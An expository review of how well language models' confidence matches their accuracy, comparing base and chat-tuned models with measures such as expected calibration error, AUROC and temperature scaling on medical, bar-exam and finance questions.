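# Calibration of base and chat-tuned language models on medical, bar-exam and finance questions

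## How a model's confidence is compared with its accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. For example, if a language model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This matters because people now ask language models medical, legal and financial questions. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, count calibration among six properties that a medical question-answering system needs, because a confident wrong answer can hurt a patient and a system that gives every answer low confidence is of little use.

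Developers pretrain a chat model and then tune it for conversation, and the tuning can undo calibration that pretraining produced. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 made this widely known, but developers have seldom published such before-and-after comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who need both versions of a model and usually have to rely on developers who publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

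### Base models and chat-tuned models

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any tuning to follow instructions or please users. Pretraining adjusts the network to put high probability on each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a bare instruction, a base model may therefore treat it as the opening of a document and continue writing, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates with a small Ministral model. The training penalty at each step depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that is systematically overconfident receives a larger penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this. If a model is 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering that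 confidence would reduce the penalty, and pretraining should find the correction wherever it is easy to learn.

A chat-tuned model is a base model that has gone through post-training, usually in several stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows some open models through these stages. OLMo 2 7B goes through instruction tuning, then preference training, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 8B instead has a reinforcement-learning stage before its preference stage. For OLMo 3, three separate lines of post-training start from a single base model. A base model and a chat-tuned model made from it form a model pair.

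Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues a model's training on example requests paired with suitable responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes it as teaching the model format and preparing it to follow instructions. After this tuning, the model responds to a question by answering it. The training still rewards good next-token probabilities, but on a much narrower body of text than pretraining.

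Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to people's judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the judgements, without a reward model. Neither procedure compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers are true. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference training also exaggerates people's preferences, so that where 70% of people prefer one response to another, the tuned model may favour it by far more than 70 to 30. They argue that this "preference collapse" spreads to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not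 that option is correct.

### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same model and question. An exam question printed by Xiao and colleagues can illustrate each method: "Which of the following is very difficult to induce antibody?" The options are (A) polysaccharide, (B) protein, (C) antigen and (D) effector, and the answer key gives A. The probabilities and replies that follow are invented for illustration.

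Answer-letter confidence is the probability a model assigns to an option letter, rescaled so that the options sum to one. The prompt gives the question and the lettered options, then stops where the answer letter should come. Suppose the model assigns 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.06 to D, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing each option's probability by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so the model's answer is A, with confidence 0.60. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model must see the options before choosing. Otherwise, the probability of one answer is split between paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Letters avoid this because a single token stands for the whole answer.

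Stated confidence is a probability or score that the model writes when asked how sure it is. For the antibody item, a second prompt repeats the question and the answer "polysaccharide" and asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that this answer is correct. The prompt in *BaseCal* (2026) also tells the model to reply with only that number. The model might write 0.95, although its answer-letter confidence was 0.60. Chat-tuned models tend to give a few high numbers repeatedly. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, found this pattern and no correlation between stated scores and accuracy across the instruction-tuned models it covered. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six chat-tuned models the same answers twice, once as the model's own earlier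 reply and once as the user's suggestion. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

Sampling confidence is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning. It suits questions without answer options, so the antibody item becomes "What kind of molecule rarely provokes antibodies?" If seven of ten replies mean polysaccharides, in various wordings, two mean lipids and one means nucleic acids, the answer is polysaccharides and the sampling confidence is 0.70. The replies have to be grouped by meaning, and Nakkiran and colleagues do this with another language model, which reduces each reply to a short standard form. Sampling confidence also depends on how random the sampling is. Nakkiran and colleagues draw from the model's unaltered probabilities, whereas *BaseCal* samples at a setting that favours more likely words,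 which tends to make replies agree more often.

Some studies use P(True), a hybrid method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to the "true" option. Like stated confidence, P(True) concerns one proposed answer, but it comes from the model's token probabilities rather than a number the model writes.

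For base models, researchers mostly use answer-letter confidence. A base model has not been trained to answer requests, so when asked how sure it is, it may produce any text that could plausibly come next in a document. But if a prompt lists four lettered options and ends in "Answer:", the likely continuation is a letter, and the model was pretrained to predict continuations. The test also needs only one prediction per question and no human judgement of free text.

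The other measures can still be used on base models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models by sampling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six base models for percentages, and for every model the calibration error (defined below) was much larger than with answer letters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.35 with percentages and 0.07 with answer letters. The two tests were not identical, since the percentage prompt asked about each option separately, but the difference is too large to ignore. A study that compares a chat-tuned model's stated confidence with its base model's answer-letter confidence changes both the training and the measure.

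### Expected calibration error

Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, for example all those between 0.9 and 1.0, and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. A calibration plot graphs that share against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

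Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula as

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N the number of all answers, accₘ the share of correct answers in the bin and confₘ the bin's average confidence.

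For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.60. If 48 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, accuracy is 48/60 = 0.80 in the first bin, 0.15 below the confidence, and 24/40 = 0.60 in the second, equal to the confidence. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. All of the error comes from the high-confidence answers, but the ECE alone doesn't show this. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Seeing that requires the plot, or the average confidence alongside the overall accuracy (here 0.81 and 0.72).

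Studies apply the formula differently. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use ten bins and count only the model's confidence in its top answer. Kadavath and colleagues do the same but put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and include the model's confidence in all four options of every question, three of which are wrong.

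That last choice can change the result considerably. In the example, the 60 answers at 0.95 have an error of 0.15 when only the top answer is scored. If the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over the other three options, each gets a confidence of about 0.017 and is correct about 6.7% of the time, an error of 0.05. The average error over all four options is then 0.075, half the first figure, even though the model's answers are the same. ECE values from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers score the same way, and small question sets add noise.

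### Accuracy, ranking and the Brier score

A model can be well calibrated and still answer poorly. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme example of a guesser that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options. If the correct letters are evenly spread, it is right 25% of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not capture, with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can be badly overconfident and still rank its answers well. Good ranking is enough for a hospital that wants to send the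 least certain tenth of answers to a doctor, but a doctor who reads "90% sure" beside a diagnosis needs that figure to be calibrated.

The Brier score responds to both. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it is useful alongside ECE because a model can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, while the Brier score is lowest only when the confidences match the true frequencies.

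The 100 answers from the worked example show the differences. In the table the answers stay the same and only the confidences change.

| Confidence in the group of 60 / the group of 40 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.60 (as given) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.206 |
| 0.80 / 0.60 (corrected) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 |
| 0.72 / 0.72 (the same for all) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |

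Correcting the first group's confidence brings the ECE to zero and leaves the ranking unchanged. Assigning a confidence of 0.72 to every answer also brings the ECE to zero but removes the ranking, a loss that shows up only in the AUROC and the Brier score.

### Temperature scaling

Some miscalibration is easy to repair after training. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

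pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zₖ is the logit of option k. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The option with the highest logit keeps its place, so accuracy does not change.

The same operation can be done on probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the total. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 on their own chat-tuned models, which makes the power 0.4. If the option probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, this turns 0.97 into 0.988 and each 0.01 into 0.158. Dividing by their sum, 1.463, gives about 0.68 for the top option and 0.11 for each of the others.

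Guo and colleagues choose the temperature on a set of questions with known answers, taking the value that makes the correct answers most probable. For one image classifier, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Choosing a temperature this way for a language model also requires labelled questions, which Luo and colleagues note take experts and time to produce in a field like medicine. Their own method needs no labelled questions because it uses the base model's confidence as the reference.

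Temperature scaling uses one number for every answer, so correcting overconfident answers also changes well-calibrated ones. In the 100-answer example, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the overconfident 0.95 to 0.80, matching the accuracy of those answers. It would also lower the well-calibrated 0.60 to about 0.46 (again with the leftover probability spread evenly), so the ECE would fall only from 0.09 to about 0.06. We can therefore infer that tuning has mostly stretched a chat model's probabilities by a common factor if temperature scaling works well, and that it has distorted them less regularly if scaling works badly.

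### The question sets

MMLU, the usual test of general knowledge in this literature, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. The subjects include professional medicine, law and accounting, so researchers can compare these fields using the same question format.

Most of the medical questions come from three sources. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. MedMCQA draws on entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and its questions are often short. The third source is the official USMLE practice material, the Self-Assessment and the Sample Exam, produced by the organizations that run the exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used both.

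The law questions come from the Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in most US states. It has 200 four-option questions, many of which describe a dispute and ask how a court should decide it. For finance, researchers use mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals take in three levels. CFA multiple-choice questions have three options, while questions in the other fields mostly have four. A random guess on a CFA question is therefore right a third of the time, and answer-letter confidence in the top option is never below a third.

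### The calibration gap

The calibration gap is the chat-tuned model's ECE minus its base model's ECE on the same questions. A positive gap means that calibration is worse after chat tuning. Guo and colleagues use the same phrase for the distance between confidence and accuracy within one bin. The gap is better than the chat-tuned model's ECE alone for judging whether tuning does more harm in medicine, law or finance than in general knowledge, because a field's ECE may be high only as a result of the base model's poor calibration there.

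The calibration gap between a base model and its chat-tuned version depends on how the researcher formats the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and measured an ECE of 0.066 for the base model. The chat-tuned model had an ECE of 0.118 with the same plain prompt and 0.167 with the chat format it normally receives. Using the plain prompt for both models isolates the effect of the training, while the chat format is closer to normal use. Despite its higher ECE, the chat-tuned model was more accurate, scoring 69% in either format compared with 63% for the base model.

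## Anthropic's 2022 test and the GPT-4 calibration plots

The view that pretraining leaves a language model calibrated and chat tuning damages that calibration comes largely from two publications by AI companies. In 2022, Anthropic tested its own models, nearly all of them base models, and included a short experiment on chat-tuned ones. In 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after chat tuning. Neither company reported separate results for medicine, law or finance, but later papers on calibration routinely cite one or both publications.

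### Anthropic's base models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They measured the models' confidence in answer letters on MMLU and on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. They also used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them.

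Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. But Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks. A base model could therefore do poorly on a hard professional exam and still assign well-calibrated probabilities to its answers.

These results depended on how the researchers wrote the questions. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. It also got worse when the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to weigh the given options against each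 other. Judging whether any of them is correct is a different task, and is closer to what patients and clients need, since they rarely supply a list of options.

The MMLU results also combine all 57 subjects. When the researchers put solved examples in an MMLU prompt, they drew them at random from the whole test, so a medical question could follow examples from history or physics.

### One temperature for the chat-tuned models

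Kadavath and colleagues then ran "a quick experiment" on a chat-tuned model, which Anthropic had trained from the same base models using RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. The model's confidence in its answer letters looked very badly calibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They then divided the logits by a single temperature of 2.5, which largely fixed the calibration on all three evaluations they tried.

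The following calculation shows the kind of miscalibration that a single temperature can correct. Suppose the base model was calibrated and tuning only multiplied every logit by 2.5. The table shows how tuning would change the model's confidence in the top answer to a four-option question, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three options.

| Base model's confidence (calibrated) | Confidence after tuning | Overconfidence |
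|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

The tuned model would look badly overconfident, especially on questions where the base model was unsure. But it would give the same answers as the base model, and dividing its logits by 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. One temperature worked on three tasks, so much of the miscalibration in Anthropic's model probably came from this kind of scaling. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

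"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Developers have since added further stages of reinforcement learning, such as OLMo 2's training on checkable tasks, so the 2022 temperature adjustment may not work for newer models.

### The two GPT-4 plots

The limitations section of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two calibration plots, with the base model on the left and the post-trained model on the right. Both use the same subset of MMLU, but OpenAI does not say which questions it contains or how many.

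The horizontal axis shows confidence, which OpenAI took from the model's log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so −0.69 corresponds to a probability of 0.50. According to the caption, OpenAI binned the model's confidence in each of the four options, A to D, not only in the one it chose. The vertical axis shows accuracy within each bin.

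In the left plot the points lie almost on the diagonal, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007. In the right plot they lie far from it, and the ECE is 0.074, a calibration gap of 0.067. OpenAI writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly", but the report gives no statistical test.

In a plot of all four options, three of the four entries for each question are wrong answers, so the low-confidence end is crowded with options the model did not choose. If the model is overconfident in its top answers, the points at the right-hand end fall below the diagonal. The points at the left-hand end then tend to rise above it, because the options the model did not choose are correct more often than its probabilities imply. These left-hand points result from the same overconfidence in the top answers, although they look like underconfidence when viewed alone.

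### Top-answer and all-option error

In the 100-answer example, scoring all four options instead of only the top answer halved the error on the overconfident answers, from 0.15 to 0.075. This happens because a model's confidences in a question's options add up to one, and exactly one option is correct. If the top answers are overconfident by d, the other options together must be underconfident by d.

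Averaged over all the options, the error is therefore about

2d / k

where k is the number of options. The all-option figure is half the top-answer figure for a four-option question and two thirds of it for a three-option CFA question. With two options the figures are equal. The formula is exact only if top answers and rejected options fall into different bins and the errors within each group all run in the same direction. Otherwise some errors can cancel out, or the rejected options can have larger errors among themselves.

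Kadavath and colleagues used both methods in one paper. They plotted every option but calculated ECE from only the top answer, to match the convention in other work.

OpenAI does not say exactly how it computed ECE. If it used the same all-option bins as the plots, then 0.007 and 0.074 correspond to top-answer errors of roughly 0.014 and 0.15, a calibration gap of about 0.13. If it counted only top answers, the gap is 0.067. Anyone comparing GPT-4 with a model from another paper has to allow for this factor of two. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, for example, plots only the probability of the selected answer on medical licensing questions.

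GPT-4's accuracy is another reason for caution. OpenAI reports that the base model answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.136 on average, which happens if it puts all its probability on one option every time. By the formula above, its all-option ECE would then be 0.068, slightly below the 0.074 that OpenAI reports. The chat-tuned model may have been less accurate on this subset or underconfident on some questions, or OpenAI may have computed the ECE differently, for example by giving every bin the same weight. The report does not contain enough information to tell which of these explains the difference.

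### Accuracy before and after post-training

A model's calibration can get worse because its confidence rises or because its accuracy falls. A fall in accuracy is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4, which averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam benchmark before RLHF and 74.0% after. If its confidence had stayed the same, its accuracy would have had to fall by about seven percentage points to produce a top-answer gap of 0.067, or by about 13 points if OpenAI's figures are all-option errors.

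The average covers 28 sets of questions and gives each the same weight, however long it is. The chat-tuned model did better on 13 of them and worse on 15. The rows closest to medicine, law and finance are these:

| Question set | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Law School Admission Test (LSAT) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
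| Advanced Placement Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Advanced Placement Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 sets | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

MKSAP, a bank of practice questions for doctors in internal medicine, is the only large professional set. The chat-tuned model got about 34 fewer of its questions right than the base model. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that tuning made GPT-4 less accurate in medicine. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but would require their individual answers.

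The economics results come from high-school courses, and the drop in microeconomics is four questions out of 30. The LSAT tests reasoning and reading and does not require knowledge of law. OpenAI gives no bar-exam score for the base model.

The exam scores also come from a different procedure than the plots. For the exams, OpenAI's prompt included solved examples with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before giving a letter. The plots use the log-probabilities of the letters. OpenAI doesn't report accuracy for either model on the MMLU subset, or confidence for the exam answers. The MKSAP row therefore shows how medical accuracy changed with tuning, but not how medical calibration changed.

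Post-training also made some of GPT-4's answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF. A developer who looked only at accuracy on these tests would have had no reason to suspect that calibration had worsened.

### What the plots leave out

The most important omission for professional questions is a breakdown by subject. OpenAI's plots pool whatever MMLU subjects the subset contained, so an overall gap of 0.067 could combine a much larger gap in law with almost none in medicine, or the reverse.

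The plots also have no error bars. If a bin held 100 options and about 80% were correct, the standard error would be four percentage points, so a point could sit that far from the diagonal by chance. The subset was probably large, because noise in a small sample would make an ECE as low as 0.007 unlikely even for a perfectly calibrated model. But without the number of answers in each bin, readers can't tell which deviations in the right-hand plot are reliable.

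OpenAI does not describe the prompt behind the plots either. For GPT-4's headline MMLU score, it gave the base model five solved examples, but it doesn't say whether it did the same for the plots, or whether the chat-tuned model received its questions in chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that all earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format. In their test of Llama 3.1 8B, the chat format roughly doubled the calibration gap. If OpenAI used the chat format, some of GPT-4's gap may come from the format, and the plots can't separate that effect from the effect of chat tuning.

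The plots also don't show which stage of post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. OpenAI says that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withholds further details of its training method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a much smaller open model, Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with their theory that calibration comes from the penalty used in pretraining, which instruction tuning also uses and DPO does not. The result suggests that preference training is the likelier cause in GPT-4 as well, but the evidence is indirect because Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and tested DPO rather than RLHF.

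Later papers sometimes conclude more from the GPT-4 plots than OpenAI's data support. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for example, cite OpenAI for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The plots show the combined effect of all post-training on one model, measured on one set of questions.

### Tests of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's comparison because OpenAI has not released the weights of the GPT-4 base model, but they can apply the same method to other models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did so in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They gave each model all 14,042 MMLU test questions without solved examples and measured its confidence in the answer letters. As a check, they ran GPT-3.5 with five solved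 examples, and it answered 71% of the questions correctly, close to the 70% in OpenAI's report.

For their main analysis, they selected 350 questions for each model, 35 from each of ten subjects, spread roughly evenly over the range of confidence. Both models tended to be overconfident:

| Model | Accuracy on the 350 questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.154 | 0.746 |

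The models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The ECE values apply only to the selected questions, not to MMLU as a whole, because the selection favoured questions the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the full set, after the researchers discarded the 8.7% of its answers that were incomplete.

These results independently confirm that OpenAI's method finds overconfidence in other tuned models, but they don't show that tuning caused it, because Steyvers and colleagues tested no base model. An ECE of 0.104 could mean that tuning damaged a well-calibrated base model or that the base model was already overconfident.

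The study also measured how confident people were in the models' answers, which OpenAI did not. Chat users normally see an explanation, not the probability of each answer letter. Participants read GPT-3.5's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates had an ECE of 0.264, compared with 0.104 for the model's own probabilities, mainly because people trusted the answers too much. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

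## GPT-4 and later chat models on medical licensing questions

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, reports the accuracy of both the released chat-tuned GPT-4 and its unreleased base model, GPT-4-base, on medical exam questions. It reports calibration only for the released model. Researchers who have since tested newer commercial models on medical exams had no base models to compare them with.

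### The prompt and the bias on the option letters

Nori and colleagues used one short prompt for all their multiple-choice questions. It consists of a line introducing a set of medical questions with answers, the question, its lettered options, and "Answer:" followed by an opening bracket, so that a letter should come next. The five-shot version starts with five solved questions drawn at random from the same question set, while the zero-shot version has none. For the released model, they changed the prompt slightly to simulate a conversation, so the two models did not receive exactly the same text.

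A chat-tuned model may still start its reply with a word such as "The". To prevent this, the researchers used a setting in OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs call a model) that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. They added 25 to the logit of every option letter. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so this multiplies the weight of each letter by e²⁵, about 72 billion. For any two letters, the factor cancels:

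exp(z_A + 25) / exp(z_B + 25) = exp(z_A) / exp(z_B)

The letters therefore keep their relative probabilities, and only the other tokens lose probability. In the earlier antibody example, the model assigned 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 to the four letters and 0.10 to other tokens. With the bias, the other tokens together fall to about two trillionths, and the letters rise to 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. Dividing the original letter probabilities by their sum gives the same numbers, so the bias produces answer-letter confidence directly. It also hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all, since a model that originally gave the letters one chance in a million would still produce one almost every time.

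### Accuracy of GPT-4-base and the released model

GPT-4-base was slightly more accurate than the released model on nearly every question set. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on the official USMLE material for each of the exam's three steps and on the US questions in MedQA.

| Question set | Base, five-shot | Released, five-shot | Base, zero-shot | Released, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
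| Self-Assessment, Step 1 | 86.72 | 85.21 | 85.38 | 83.46 |
| Self-Assessment, Step 2 | 91.50 | 89.50 | 90.62 | 84.75 |
| Self-Assessment, Step 3 | 85.23 | 83.52 | 85.23 | 81.25 |
| Sample Exam, Step 1 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 84.87 | 80.67 |
| Sample Exam, Step 2 | 85.00 | 83.33 | 86.67 | 81.67 |
| Sample Exam, Step 3 | 92.70 | 90.71 | 93.43 | 89.78 |
| MedQA, four options | 86.10 | 81.38 | 84.45 | 78.87 |
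| MedQA, five options | 82.25 | 78.63 | 81.38 | 74.71 |

The Self-Assessment has 2,173 questions. With five examples, the base model scored 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the released model on each step, or roughly 33 to 43 more correct answers in total. Its lead was larger on MedQA, and usually larger without examples. Of the study's medical question sets, the released model scored higher only on MMLU's professional medicine questions, and only with five examples (93.75% against 92.65%).

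In OpenAI's exam results, GPT-4's score on internal medicine questions for doctors fell by about three points after post-training, which could have been chance. The results here come from different medical questions and nearly all show a drop too, so GPT-4 probably lost a few points of medical accuracy in post-training, at least when it had to answer with a single letter. The change to the prompt may account for some of the difference.

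The 4.7-point drop in five-shot accuracy on four-option MedQA would by itself add 0.047 to the model's average overconfidence. The accuracy figures don't show whether GPT-4's confidence on these questions also rose.

### The USMLE calibration plot

Nori and colleagues plotted the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on USMLE questions, using the probability each model assigned to its selected answer as its confidence. On questions where GPT-4's confidence averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

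On the two USMLE sets combined, GPT-3.5 answered 50% to 54% of questions correctly, depending on the prompt, so its very confident answers were hardly more accurate than its average answer. GPT-4 answered 84% to 87% of all questions correctly and 93% of those where it was about 96% confident, so its confidence was somewhat informative. Part of GPT-4's better calibration comes from being right more often, because a model that is nearly certain of every answer is overconfident by roughly its error rate.

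The researchers suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in their training data and post-training, and the comparison cannot separate these influences. Neither the plot nor the text reports calibration for GPT-4-base, so the paper does not show the calibration gap between base and chat-tuned GPT-4 on these questions, although the researchers had access to both models. For the released model, the paper provides a plot and quotes one bin, but gives no expected calibration error (ECE).

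A model that had memorised the questions could look well calibrated, because it would be both certain and right. The researchers checked for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the opening of test items and asking it to complete them. It never reproduced half or more of a USMLE item, but it reproduced 17% of the items from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension set, almost word for word. This makes memorisation of the USMLE items less likely, though the researchers note that their method can miss it.

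### Letter probabilities and stated confidence on MedQA

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine chat-tuned models on about 2,500 US MedQA questions (the paper gives both 2,522 and 2,487). A single prompt asked each model for the letter of its answer, then for its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded that rating and the letter's probability from the API. They did not rescale the letter probabilities to sum to one, so any probability on other tokens makes their figure slightly lower than answer-letter confidence.

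Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The models mostly gave ratings in multiples of five, and typical ratings ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. Letter probability separated right from wrong answers better in all nine models. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.71 and 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

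GPT-4 assigned very high probabilities to nearly all its answers, but those probabilities still ranked the answers well. The typical probability for an answer letter rounded to 100%, as did the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers above that cut-off, 94% were right, compared with 57% of those below it, so tiny differences near the top of the scale were informative. Tuning would have this effect if it multiplied a calibrated model's logits by a common factor greater than one.

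Bentegeac and colleagues measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that sets the bin boundaries according to where the answers fall. The error was under 10% for GPT-4o, over 30% for GPT-3.5 and over 40% for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The paper does not specify whether the last two figures refer to letter probabilities or to the confidence ratings the models wrote, but the Phi-3-Mini figure almost certainly refers to the written ratings. Only about 30% of that model's answers had a letter probability above 0.92, so its average letter probability was at most about 0.94. Its accuracy was 56.5%, so its average overconfidence by that measure was at most about 0.38, which is below the reported error of over 40%.

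GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with letter probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Much of this low error is due to its 89% accuracy, since assigning a confidence of 0.89 to every answer would have scored 0.098.

### Open chat models on residency exams

Newer open models can still be badly overconfident. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four chat-tuned models released in 2025 on 1,552 four-option questions from eight years of the Spanish MIR, the exam used to allocate specialist training posts to doctors. The options were numbered, so they measured answer-letter confidence with numbers instead of letters. They asked each model for only the number of the correct option, read the probability it gave each number, and rescaled the four probabilities to sum to one.

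| Model | Confidence, 2018–2024 exams | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.988 | 75.6% | 0.234 | 0.222 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.941 | 72.9% | 0.214 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.972 | 75.2% | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.913 | 61.6% | 0.297 | 0.261 |

Candidates sat the 2025 exam in January 2026, after the release of all four models, so its questions could not have been in the training data. The models were at least as accurate on it as on the older exams and were still clearly overconfident. Memorisation therefore does not seem to have distorted the earlier results much.

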